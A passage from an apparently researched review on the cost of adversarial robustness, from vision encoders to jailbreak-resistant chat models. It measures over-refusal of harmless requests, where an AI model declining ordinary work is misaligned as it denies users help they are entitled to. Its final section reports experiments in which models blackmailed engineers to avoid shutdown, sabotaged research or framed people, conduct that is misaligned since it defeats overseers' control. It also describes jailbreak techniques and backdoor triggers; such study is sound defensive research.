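| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 60.0% | 46.1% | 91.7% | 37.8% |

On ImageNet, ΔCLIP's accuracy is less than two points below that of OpenAI's model, and its robust accuracy is 60.0%, while OpenAI's model has none. TeCoA appears just as accurate on ImageNet, but only because it was fine-tuned on that dataset. On Cars it is right less than half as often as OpenAI's model, and on ImageNet-A only about a quarter as often. A developer who tested TeCoA only on ImageNet would have missed most of its loss in accuracy. Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that short fine-tuning overfits to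 ImageNet, whose images are much less varied than those on the web.

ΔCLIP's apparent weakness on ImageNet-A, where it scores 46.1% and OpenAI's model scores 77.5%, is hard to attribute to robustness. OpenCLIP, which had no adversarial training, scores only 46.5%, and Wang, Xie and colleagues note that OpenAI's private training data tends to help on this test. EuroSAT is better evidence of a real loss, since OpenAI's model and OpenCLIP both score above 60% there and ΔCLIP scores 37.8%.

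The 1.8-point difference on ImageNet between ΔCLIP and OpenAI's model probably understates how much adversarial training lowers standard accuracy, because ΔCLIP also differs in ways that could raise it. ΔCLIP has a larger encoder (ViT-H instead of ViT-L) and had more than a billion training images instead of 400 million. It also trained partly on synthetic captions and with an additional captioning loss. The right comparison would be with a ViT-H trained without adversarial training on the same data and captions.

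#### Adding a language model

LLaVA is an assistant that answers questions about pictures. It passes the output of a CLIP image encoder to a language model, and developers then train it on examples of instructions and answers, which is called instruction tuning. Wang, Xie and colleagues built one version, ΔLLaVA, with ΔCLIP as its encoder. For another, Δ²LLaVA, they also attacked the images during instruction tuning.

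On VQAv2, a test of questions about photographs, instruction tuning against attacks of up to 8/255 raised accuracy under attacks of that size from 41.1% to 52.4%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 74.8% to 69.5%. Training for more robustness therefore brought the trade-off back, even though the encoder had already trained on billions of attacked images.

They tried the same adversarial instruction tuning on a LLaVA with an ordinary CLIP encoder, which produced "a completely crashed model". Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, independently found the same failure and measured it. With an ordinary encoder, adversarial instruction tuning lowered the average CIDEr captioning score on unaltered images from 100.3 to 54.8, and the score under a strong attack fell to zero. (CIDEr measures how well a caption agrees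 with ones written by people, and can exceed 100.) Accuracy on questions about images fell from 54.5% to 36.5%, and accuracy under attack was also zero.

A likely reason is that the attack corrupts the encoder's outputs before they reach the language model. In Malik's experiments, the similarity between the encoder's outputs for an attacked image and for the original was 0.53 for ordinary CLIP and about 0.95 for the robust encoder, on a scale where 1 means that the outputs point in the same direction. A language model trained on the corrupted outputs may learn to rely less on the picture, which would hurt it on unaltered images too. This run lost about half of its captioning score without gaining any robustness, so not every loss caused by a robust training method should be blamed on robustness.

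#### A comparison at equal size

Malik and colleagues also provide a better-matched comparison than the one for ΔCLIP. They put several encoders into LLaVA with ordinary instruction tuning. One was the ViT-L from AdvXL, taken after its training on captioned web images and without the last stage on ImageNet. It has the same capacity as OpenAI's encoder. The table gives averages over two captioning tests and four question-answering tests, with a strong attack at 8/255:

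| Image encoder | Captions, unaltered | Captions, attacked | Questions, unaltered | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| FARE, ViT-L | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| AdvXL before the ImageNet stage, ViT-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |

At equal model size, the robust encoder loses about 4% of the captioning score and 2.6 points on question answering. FARE loses about three times as much on captioning and is much less robust. Malik and colleagues then applied adversarial instruction tuning to the robust version, which raised scores under attack from 41.6 to 43.5 on captioning and from 25.9% to 30.2% on question answering. Scores on unaltered images fell to 92.1 on captioning and 49.4% on question answering.

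The ViT-H encoder from AdvXL averages 100.0 on unaltered captions, nearly the same as the ordinary ViT-L. The adversarial stage on ImageNet improved AdvXL's ImageNet classification but made it a worse general-purpose encoder, lowering its average on unaltered captions to 82.9 and its score under attack from 44.2 to 32.9. The narrow choice of images may have contributed as much to this decline as the attack, because specializing on ImageNet without an attack could also have lowered the scores.

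AdvXL and OpenAI's model were trained on different data, so even the equal-size comparison doesn't isolate the accuracy lost to robustness. If AdvXL's data were better, the true loss would be larger than 4%.

### Whether compute removes the loss

Larger training runs have repeatedly raised standard and robust accuracy together, so the losses seen in 2017 were not fixed. But most of these studies compare a large robust model with a smaller or older ordinary one. In that comparison, a bigger network, more images and longer training make up for the accuracy lost to adversarial training. The loss would be gone only if a robust model matched an ordinary one with the same network size, data and training time. None of these studies has shown that, and the closest comparison, between models of equal size, still finds a loss of a few percent.

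Comparing networks at equal compute would be a harder test for adversarial training than comparing them at equal size. One step of ten-step adversarial training takes as much compute as nine ordinary steps, so an ordinary network's developer could use the difference for a larger model or a longer run. AdvXL narrows this gap by using one to three attack steps and small images, but it can't close it, because any attack adds at least one extra pass through the network. Ordinary training can also use smaller images.

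The extra compute matters more the more accuracy an ordinary network would still gain from it. On CIFAR-10, ordinary networks are already close to 100% accuracy, so a robust network can approach them if its developer pays for enough compute. On harder tasks, both kinds of network have more room to improve, and the accuracy gap between them may last as long as ordinary training keeps benefiting from scale.

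Most of the computation for adversarial training is needed only once. A robust network takes no more computation to run than an ordinary one of the same size, and other developers can reuse it. Malik and colleagues used publicly released AdvXL encoders and obtained most of their robustness with ordinary instruction tuning, so they didn't have to repeat the adversarial training on web images.

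## Experiments on adversarial training of language models

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but users can often get past this training by rewording a request, which is called a jailbreak. One defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it to refuse anyway. The model may then lose utility, meaning it does worse on ordinary tasks, or it may over-refuse, meaning it declines harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

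### How the method changes for text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. An attacker can change an image slightly, for example by moving a pixel value from 120 to 121, but an attacker who works on the text itself has to add, remove or swap whole tokens. With a list of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible sequences of ten tokens to add. The gradient helps identify promising swaps, but the attack still has to try many of them, and doing this at every training step takes an enormous amount of computation.

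Researchers avoid this search by altering the model's internal numbers instead of its input text. The first layer turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and later layers compute further lists, called activations. Both are continuous, so PGD works on them much as it works on pixels. But the altered numbers usually don't correspond to any text a person could type, so only experiments can show whether training against these attacks protects against real jailbreaks.

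Text also has no natural budget for small changes. A change of 8/255 leaves a photograph looking the same to people. In text, adding the word "not" can reverse the right answer, and a complete rewrite may leave the meaning intact. Developers have mostly chosen budgets that trained well. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) let the attack move each embedding by 5% to 30% of the average embedding's size, depending on the model. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) set no limit on size and restricted only the number of attack steps.

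The goal of training changes too. An image classifier should give an altered image its original label. As Hu and colleagues point out, a chat model should avoid harmful output whatever prompt it receives, so an attack doesn't have to preserve the prompt's meaning. Each training example has a harmful request x, a safe answer y such as a refusal, and a harmful answer ŷ. The attack looks for the change δ that makes ŷ most likely, and training then minimizes

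$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)+\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\big]\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\big[\log f_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where f_θ is the probability that the model gives to an answer. The first term makes the refusal more likely under attack, and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The third trains the model to keep answering harmless requests helpfully.

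Without the third term, a chat model can achieve perfect robustness by refusing every request, which would make it useless. A figure for robustness therefore means little without one for over-refusal. Image classifiers have no such shortcut, because their robust accuracy can never exceed their standard accuracy.

### Robustness, utility and over-refusal in one comparison

In October 2026, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, compared five methods on three chat models and measured robustness, utility and over-refusal for each. All five methods perturb embeddings or activations during training:

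- Targeted latent adversarial training (LAT) pushes the activations towards one fixed harmful answer.
- ReFAT and DeepRefusal remove a direction in the activations that the model relies on to refuse.
- DAT, the method of Hu and colleagues, perturbs embeddings and also trains on many generated prompts.
- The target-free method, which Chen and colleagues propose, looks for many different perturbations at once.

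The target-free attack adds a small vector to an early layer and measures how far the activations in a later layer move on average. It does this for K vectors and puts the K average shifts side by side in a matrix C. It then maximizes the nuclear norm of C, which satisfies

$$\|C\|_*\le\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|c_k\|_2$$

with equality only if the shifts c₁ to c_K are all at right angles to each other. The norm is therefore largest when the shifts are both large and different. In practice, the vectors produced different kinds of harmful answer, such as role-play, code and replies in other languages.

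The table gives results for Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. The jailbreak score is the average over seven attacks, and a lower score means less harmful output. OR-Bench consists of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The win rate compares the quality of answers, with the original model set at 50%. The general tests cover science, school mathematics and common misconceptions.

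| Training | Jailbreak score | Harmless OR-Bench prompts refused | Win rate | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.7 | 9.97% | 50% | 63.9% |
| Targeted LAT | 6.6 | 38.44% | 46.31% | 61.9% |
| ReFAT | 7.2 | 29.87% | 47.74% | 61.5% |
| DeepRefusal | 6.7 | 32.33% | 48.58% | 62.3% |
| DAT | 6.3 | 27.43% | 47.82% | 63.0% |
| Target-free | 4.2 | 19.52% | 47.55% | 63.1% |

Scores on the general tests fell by at most 2.4 points, while over-refusal rose to between two and four times its original rate, so a developer who looked only at general tests would miss most of the harm. The other two models show the same pattern. On Qwen2.5-7B, general test scores fell by 2.6 to 5.4 points, and over-refusal rose from 5.58% to between 12.48% and 21.51%. On Mistral-7B, general test scores fell by 0.8 to 1.7 points, and over-refusal rose from 1.21% to between 3.33% and 4.67%.

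On Llama-3-8B, the target-free method was the most robust and also over-refused the least, so part of the over-refusal caused by the other four methods was avoidable. The same happened on Qwen2.5-7B but not on Mistral-7B, where the target-free method refused slightly more harmless prompts than three of the others. Chen and colleagues also trained on 1,000 borderline prompts from OR-Bench. These don't overlap with the test prompts but come from the same source, so over-refusal on other kinds of request may be higher than in the table.

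The four earlier methods were weak against an attack that disguises requests as programming tasks, which the average jailbreak score does not show. They lowered Llama-3-8B's score on this attack only from 22.3 to about 19, while the target-free method lowered it to 8.3. Hu and colleagues describe similar gaps, in which a model refuses a carefully optimized attack but answers the same request in the past tense or in another language. They attribute these gaps partly to the large number of examples that robust learning needs, citing the theorem of Schmidt and colleagues, and partly to the many ways to phrase a request. Their remedy resembles the use of generated images in vision. A text diffusion model writes 1,000 prompts for each harmful answer, and training uses the 16 that work best.

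### What counts as over-refusal

Measured over-refusal depends heavily on the test prompts. According to *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026), the original Llama-3-8B refuses 5.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, 25.3% in OKTest and 67.2% in OR-Bench. Chen and colleagues found a rate of only 9.97% on OR-Bench for the same model, probably because they selected different prompts from it or identified refusals differently. Comparing results within one table is therefore much safer than comparing them across papers.

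*Please refuse to answer me!* also shows that a developer can remove some over-refusal while keeping nearly all refusals of harmful prompts. Its method changes how the model chooses each token. On Llama-3-8B, this cut the average refusal rate on harmless prompts from 32.6% to 16.6%, while the rate on harmful ones fell only from 99.3% to 99.1%. SSD, another method in the comparison, raised refusals of harmful prompts to 99.9% but refused 72% of the harmless ones. As with TRADES on images, the last small gain in protection came with by far the largest loss in ordinary performance.

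Over-refusal doesn't guarantee robustness either. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 language models and found almost no correlation between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones (r = −0.032). One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. This shows that some models over-refuse for no benefit. But the models also differ in size, data and training, so the result doesn't show that developers can make a given model more robust without more over-refusal.

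The kinds of harmless prompt that a model refuses can show what it has learned. In *CHASE* (2026), an attacker model learns by reinforcement learning to rewrite harmful requests, and a defender model trains on the rewrites. On XSTest, the defender answered more than 60% of factual questions but refused more than 70% of prompts that used figurative language, asked about the privacy of fictional characters, or set a safe request in a game or story. Many jailbreaks use fiction and role-play, and *CHASE* attributes the defender's strength to these refusals. The refusals do help against such attacks, but the defender seems to have learned to refuse prompts for their style as well as for harmful content, which would make it of little use to a novelist who wanted help with a harmless scene.

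Developers have several ways to limit over-refusal. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), which introduced DeepRefusal, adds 500 prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench to the training data. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a model to refuse even when some of its internal refusal features are disabled, and warns that repeating this can lead to indiscriminate refusal. Its training objective therefore includes a term that preserves harmless behaviour, and the term's weight sets the balance between safety and utility, much as β does in TRADES. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) trains models to reason about unsafe readings of an ambiguous request without letting those readings decide the answer. It reports more robustness and less over-refusal than earlier work.

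### The injury classifier and R2D2

One of the first large experiments used people as the attackers. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had a language model continue short stories. They trained a classifier to reject any continuation in which somebody gets hurt. Contractors, some using a tool that suggested edits, then looked for injuries that the classifier missed, and the researchers added these examples to the training data.

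Adversarial training roughly doubled the time a contractor needed to find a new failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. It didn't worsen the classifier's performance on ordinary continuations. The researchers could also set a very strict threshold for rejecting text without much effect on the stories' quality. A trade-off was easy to avoid here because a story can nearly always continue without an injury, whereas someone who asks a chat model a question usually needs an answer to that question.

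*HarmBench*, by Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), introduced R2D2, an adversarial training method for chat models. During training, a gradient-guided search adds a string of tokens to each harmful request, and the model learns to refuse the modified request. The search evaluates 512 candidate strings in each of its five steps, so one attack takes 2,570 forward and backward passes through the model. Xhonneux and colleagues call R2D2 the first adversarial training method to make language models more robust against a variety of attacks.

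### Continuous attacks and the chat-template error

Xhonneux and colleagues replaced the token search with ten steps of gradient ascent on the embeddings, which take 20 passes. They built two training methods on this attack. CAT (continuous adversarial training) uses the three-part objective above, with seven harmless examples for every harmful one. CAPO (continuous adversarial preference optimization) needs no harmless examples. Its loss rewards the model for preferring the refusal to the harmful answer by a fixed margin relative to the original model, which discourages the model from drifting far enough to refuse everything.

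The complete R2D2 run took about 166 million passes, compared with 553,000 for CAPO and 234,000 for CAT. The 299-fold reduction that Xhonneux and colleagues report is for CAPO, and the reduction for CAT is about 700-fold. A single attack takes only 128.5 times less computation than one in R2D2, so much of the reduction comes from shorter runs with smaller batches.

The next table gives the results before and after training. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and MT-Bench grades written answers from 1 to 10. The harmless requests are 40 simple ones such as "Tell me a story". The last two columns give the success rates of two attacks. The first adds a string of tokens to the request, and the second has another language model rewrite it. These rates are based on 40 harmful requests, so each request counts for 2.5 percentage points.

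| Model | Training | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered | Added tokens | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | before | 38.9% | 5.76 | 100% | 70% | 27.5% |
| | CAT | 38.3% | 4.64 | 100% | 5% | 15% |
| | CAPO | 37.5% | 4.58 | 100% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | before | 69.4% | 8.14 | 97.5% | 25% | 40% |
| | CAT | 67.3% | 7.39 | 65% | 5% | 40% |
| | CAPO | 67.2% | 7.53 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
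| Mistral-7B | before | 54.3% | 6.74 | 100% | 87.5% | 90% |
| | CAT | 50.7% | 5.81 | 100% | 17.5% | 77.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | before | 43.2% | 6.27 | 97.5% | 42.5% | 0% |
| | CAT | 43.0% | 6.04 | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| Zephyr-7B | before | 60.3% | 7.28 | 100% | 75% | 87.5% |
| | CAT | 56.7% | 5.51 | 99% | 5% | 10% |
| | R2D2 | 61.7% | 5.74 | 42.5% | 0% | 60% |

(The 99% for Zephyr can't be exact with 40 requests, and a chart in the same paper has 97.5%.)

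Training on embedding attacks clearly protected these models against attacks in real text, but not evenly. With CAT, the rewriting attack still succeeded against Mistral-7B 77.5% of the time. MMLU scores fell by less than four points in every case, but most models' MT-Bench scores fell by 0.6 to 1.8 points out of 10. Phi-3-mini with CAT refused 35% of the harmless requests and was no more robust to rewriting than before. CAPO made the same model robust to both attacks, and it still answered 90% of harmless requests, so CAT's extra refusals were not necessary for robustness.

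#### Testing safety and utility in different modes

The R2D2 row looks contradictory. The model scored 61.7% on MMLU, slightly higher than the ordinary Zephyr, but refused more than half of the simple harmless requests. The difference comes from the chat template, the markers that show where the user's message begins and ends and where the model's answer should start. Researchers tested safety with the template, as users would encounter the model, but ran standard tests such as MMLU without it, giving the model bare text to complete.

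R2D2 had trained the model to refuse within a chat. Without the chat template, the model hardly behaved as a chat assistant, so the refusals disappeared and its knowledge looked undamaged. Some tests can't detect refusals. ARC, a set of school science questions, only compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed answers, none of which is a refusal.

Xhonneux and colleagues asked the 5,700 MMLU questions again with the template. The R2D2 model refused 308 of them and Zephyr with CAT refused 217, while the ordinary Zephyr refused none. Judged without the template, R2D2 seems to cost nothing in utility. On MMLU with the template, it costs at least the answers to about 5% of the questions, and on short harmless commands it costs 57.5% of the answers. (The comparison with Zephyr is approximate, because the R2D2 model was a separate adaptation of the same underlying Mistral model.)

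The training data explains the gap between 5% and 57.5%. Most of its harmful requests were commands, starting with phrases like "Tell me" or "Give instructions", and the R2D2 model had learned to associate commands with harm. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", and it sometimes answered harmful requests too when they were polite. Such a shortcut causes over-refusal and makes the model easier to attack. Better training data could remove both problems.

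#### The part of the loss that comes from the attack

A drop in utility after adversarial training could come from the attack or simply from further training on a narrow set of examples. Xhonneux and colleagues provide a control for CAPO by running it on two models without the attack. The table gives changes in percentage points from the original model:

| Model | Training | MMLU | ARC, easy | ARC, hard | Success of added tokens |
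|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | without attack | −0.1 | +9.4 | +10.7 | −2.5 |
| Gemma-2B | with attack | −1.4 | −2.6 | −4.4 | −52.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | without attack | −4.1 | −2.1 | −5.9 | +2.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | with attack | −2.2 | +0.5 | −5.3 | −25 |

The robustness came from the attack used in training, since training without it hardly changed the attack success rate. The effect on utility differed between the two models. On Gemma-2B, training with the attack gave ARC scores 12 to 15 points lower than the same training without it, a much larger loss than the before-and-after difference. On Phi-3-mini, scores were slightly higher with the attack than without it, so the further training itself caused the loss. Two small models are too few to show which case is more typical. Most later studies compare a robust model only with the original, which doesn't separate the effect of the attack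 from that of further training.

As with images, the strength of the attack used in training affects both robustness and utility. Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven versions of Gemma-2B with different attack budgets and loss settings. The results ranged from very robust models with no useful ability left to less robust models that were slightly more capable than the original. A single attack step worked about as well as ten, with somewhat lower utility. *MixAT* (2025) later combined embedding attacks with attacks on the text itself and reported considerably more robustness than either kind of training alone.

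### Latent adversarial training

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) attacked the model's activations instead of its prompt. They argued that ordinary safety training tends to suppress harmful abilities without removing them, and that an attack on the activations can reach those abilities more directly. Their attack perturbed the activations at four layers spread through the network, with an ℓ2 limit at each layer, to push the model towards a specific harmful answer. They trained the model to refuse despite the perturbation, and used a penalty on harmless conversations to keep its answers close to those of the original model.

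One experiment compared three versions of Llama-3-8B: the original, one with refusal training but no attacks, and one trained with attacks on both embeddings and activations. A prefilling attack supplies the beginning of the model's answer.

| Training | MMLU | Harmless requests answered | Rewriting | Prefilling | Added tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.8% | 100% | 8.9% | 48.8% | 19.7% |
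| Refusal training | 63.9% | 100% | 14.3% | 13.5% | 3.9% |
| Latent adversarial training | 61.3% | 99.8% | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% |

Refusal training without an attack stopped most of the prefilling and added-token attacks and didn't lower the MMLU score. Adding attacks to the training reduced the remaining success rates further but lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points, while the MT-Bench score hardly changed. The success rates may be too high for all three models, because Sheshadri and colleagues checked by hand and found that their automatic grader sometimes counted failed attacks as successes.

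By this measure, latent adversarial training causes almost no over-refusal. But Chen and colleagues found that their version raised the same model's refusal rate on OR-Bench prompts from 9.97% to 38.44%. Sheshadri and colleagues used GPT-4 to write harmless requests in the style of their harmful ones. The original model answered all of these, so the test was probably too easy to reveal much over-refusal. The two groups also trained on different data, which may explain part of the difference.

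Sheshadri and colleagues also trained their own R2D2 version of Llama-2-7B, which answered 93.8% of their harmless requests, compared with 97.6% for the original model. The 42.5% that Xhonneux and colleagues measured for a different R2D2 model therefore doesn't apply to every model trained with the method. Latent training needed over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours, so counting passes exaggerates how much GPU time it saves.

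The same technique can remove other behaviours, with different effects on utility. Some models have a backdoor, a hidden trigger phrase that turns off their safety training. Adding latent attacks to the training helped to remove five such backdoors without knowledge of the trigger, and lowered MMLU by less than one point. When Llama-2-7B was trained to forget the Harry Potter books, adding latent attacks made the forgetting more thorough but lowered MMLU from 45.6% to 43.9%. The original model scored 46.7%.

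### Model size, training compute and attack compute

All these chat models have between 2 and 8 billion parameters, so they can't show what happens as models grow. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie et al., 2025) covers three orders of magnitude in size. It uses ten Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters after adaptation as classifiers, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion.

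Six of the tests were classification tasks, in which success is unambiguous and even tiny models can do well. The models had to recognize spam, recognize positive film reviews, choose the more helpful of two conversations, choose the more harmless of two conversations, check whether two passwords match, and say which of two words is longer. A seventh test measured whether Qwen2.5 chat models refuse harmful requests. The attacks added 10 or 25 tokens to the text, and an attack counted only if the model was right beforehand, so that a weak classifier's ordinary mistakes would not affect the measure of robustness.

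#### Size without adversarial training

Larger models weren't reliably more robust. On film reviews, the gradient-guided attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and on word length, size made no difference. The Qwen2.5 results were just as mixed, but larger Qwen2.5 chat models were better at resisting attacks on their refusals, which Howe and colleagues attribute to the safety training they had already received.

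#### What adversarial training adds

In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model to create 200 new adversarial examples. They then trained it on 1,000 examples drawn from the original data and all the adversarial examples created so far. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes.

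Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more total computation because each round takes more arithmetic in a larger network. They also generalized better. When the attacker inserted the tokens near the end of the text instead of at the very end, the larger Pythia models kept most of their robustness on spam, while smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. No Pythia model reliably resisted tokens inserted at the beginning of the text.

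Adversarial training took little compute compared with pretraining, the initial training on general text. Before adversarial training, an attack using 0.0001% of the pretraining compute succeeded about half the time against Pythia models trained to detect spam. Adversarial training with 0.001% of the pretraining compute lowered the success rate to under 10%. In vision, generating the attacks had usually multiplied the compute of the whole training run.

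#### Attackers gain more from each doubling

Howe and colleagues also measured how much compute an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time as the defender trains for longer. At every model size they tested, each time the defender doubled its compute, the attacker could maintain that success rate by increasing its own by less than a factor of two. If both sides double their compute, the attack therefore succeeds more often. A robustness figure measured against an attack of fixed strength will go out of date as computation gets cheaper.

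The trend across model sizes is more favourable to the defender. Attacking a larger model takes more compute for a given amount of adversarial training, and if this continues, attacking could eventually take more compute than defending. This projection is based on classifiers with up to 12 billion parameters and attacks that add a few tokens. The balance of compute was less favourable to the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

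#### Accuracy on unaltered text

Accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved during adversarial training. With the gradient-guided attack, every Pythia model kept or improved its initial accuracy on every task. The smallest model started at 98% on spam and 86% on film reviews, and the largest at 99% and about 96%. Each test set had 500 examples, so a loss of one or two points could have gone unnoticed. The experiments also lacked a control trained for the same number of extra rounds on unaltered text, and that training might have raised accuracy further.

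Even so, these results differ sharply from the early losses on CIFAR-10. The threat model probably explains much of the difference. An attacker who changes every pixel can reverse non-robust features, but one who only adds tokens leaves every original word in place. A classifier that learned to ignore the added tokens would be as accurate under attack as without one, so the task doesn't force a loss of accuracy. A jailbreak that rewrites the whole request leaves none of the original text in place, so the model has to classify the request as harmful or harmless from the new wording alone.

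## Which findings carry over to the cost of safety training

Findings about image classifiers apply to language models only where the two kinds of system are alike. Several researchers have compared them, but most focused on how hard robustness is to achieve, and few have examined how much it reduces performance.

### Who has compared the two fields

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* traces the safety tax to adversarial training in vision and describes it as inevitable. It cites several studies of fine-tuned language models. According to the survey, Lin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and general question answering. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate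 steps before it answers, on two safety datasets. They found that better safety came with a larger loss of general ability.

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, are more concerned with measurement. Most defences proposed for image classifiers turned out to be flawed, often under attacks that already existed when the defences came out. Schwinn and colleagues warn that work on language models may repeat this cycle with worse tools. Automated attacks often fail even against a model with no defence, and jailbreaks written by hand still work better. Researchers also use language models to judge whether each answer is harmful, and these judges are often only slightly more accurate than random guessing.

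Language-model researchers also lack a useful check on their tests. An attacker who may change an image without limit can replace it with another picture, so if a classifier seems to withstand such an attack, the test must be broken. Against language models, even unlimited attacks often fail without a lot of manual work, so a failed attack doesn't show that the test is broken.

Weak tests make a model look more robust than it is, so they also make the trade-off with accuracy look smaller. In vision, one network seemed to have almost no trade-off until it was tested with AutoAttack. Similarly, a safety method may appear to make a model safe without reducing its utility only because the attacks used to test it were weak.

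Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, call adversarial examples in vision "a prototypical warmup problem of misalignment at the level of perception". They started from random noise and followed the gradient until a network was more than 90% confident that the image showed, say, a cat. They collected many such images and estimated how many independent directions they varied in. The estimate was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for RobustBench's ordinary CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. The network is therefore confident that a vast number of images show a cat when nobody would call them one.

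Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have a lower figure, but even the most robust networks remained far above the figure for photographs. Salvatore and colleagues consider this a warning for alignment in general, because getting acceptable behaviour on every possible text and image may be harder still. Their evidence concerns how hard robustness is to achieve, and doesn't show whether a network that agreed with people on all these images would be less accurate on ordinary photographs.

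Fort's earlier work is also an example of the cycle that Schwinn and colleagues describe. Fort helped develop a defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere, which scored well under AutoAttack. The perturbations that caused it to make errors also looked meaningful to people, which is often a sign of real robustness. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that the defence was less robust than its developers had claimed. The original tests suffered from gradient masking, the problem of useless gradients that had distorted earlier tests.

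### How the parts correspond

The comparison works best part by part:

| Image classifier | Language model | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | Utility | Many separate tests instead of one |
| Robust accuracy | Safe behaviour under attack or temptation | Somebody has to judge what is harmful |
| Perturbation budget | Any prompt a user can write | No limit on the size of the change |
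| AutoAttack and RobustBench | Automated attacks, human testers and various benchmarks | No common standard |
| Ordinary network of the same design | The model before safety training | The safer model has had extra training |

The most consequential difference is that safety training for chat models has no attack budget, meaning no exact limit on what the attacker may do. Tsipras and colleagues relied on such a limit to prove a ceiling on robust accuracy. Without one, nobody can state the corresponding theorem for a chat model, so the proofs about classifiers don't carry over. The experience of which measured losses later shrank, and why, may still apply.

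Judging harm causes a different problem. Schwinn and colleagues point to benchmarks that count copying copyrighted text as a safety failure. Some developers never trained their models to avoid this, and those models may copy such text even when nobody attacks them. An overall robustness score then reflects both how well a model resists attack and what its developer wanted it to avoid.

### From a measured loss to an inevitable one

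Repeated findings of a safety tax don't show that it is inevitable. Image researchers also kept finding that adversarial training reduced accuracy, but much of the loss went away with more data, larger networks and better methods.

Some of the loss in language models has proved avoidable. On Phi-3-mini, the CAPO method gave more robustness than CAT and caused fewer refusals of harmless requests. The survey reports that Lin and colleagues reduced the loss by merging models, and that the Hair method reduced it by accounting for the difficulty of training examples. A slight loss remained each time, which the survey cites as an objection, but this shows only the limits of the methods people have tried.

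Huang and colleagues measured a real loss in the model they tested, and a developer who used either dataset would have to accept it. But results from two datasets don't establish the best trade-off possible for that model. On CIFAR-10, researchers who compared only different weights in the TRADES loss would have found that standard accuracy fell steadily as robust accuracy rose, yet adding generated images to the training data improved both.

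The evidence therefore supports the first lesson, that measuring a loss doesn't show that it is inherent. Part of the loss in language models could still be inherent, and some refusals are probably unavoidable for reasons unrelated to training.

### Better-matched training data

In vision, models recovered the most standard accuracy when they were trained on additional images, and the quality of those images mattered more than their number. The clearest parallel in language models is over-refusal. Adding harmless commands to the training data would probably have stopped the R2D2 model from refusing requests such as "Tell me a story".

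Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, provide more detailed evidence on how the quality of safety data matters. They work at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Earlier research there had placed AI models in fictional dilemmas, and some models had blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues wanted to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4, so they wrote thousands of similar dilemmas in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it. They compared several kinds of training data on three tests, which gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime:

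| Added training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with answers that discuss ethics and values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of these | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples of good behaviour alone had only a small effect. The model learned much more when the AI in the examples also explained its reasons. In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only advises, yet this data worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas with about 1/28 as much text.

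The quality of the answers accounted for most of the effect. Claude produced the advice data by drafting each answer and then rewriting it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should behave. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting, the rate of misaligned actions was 19%.

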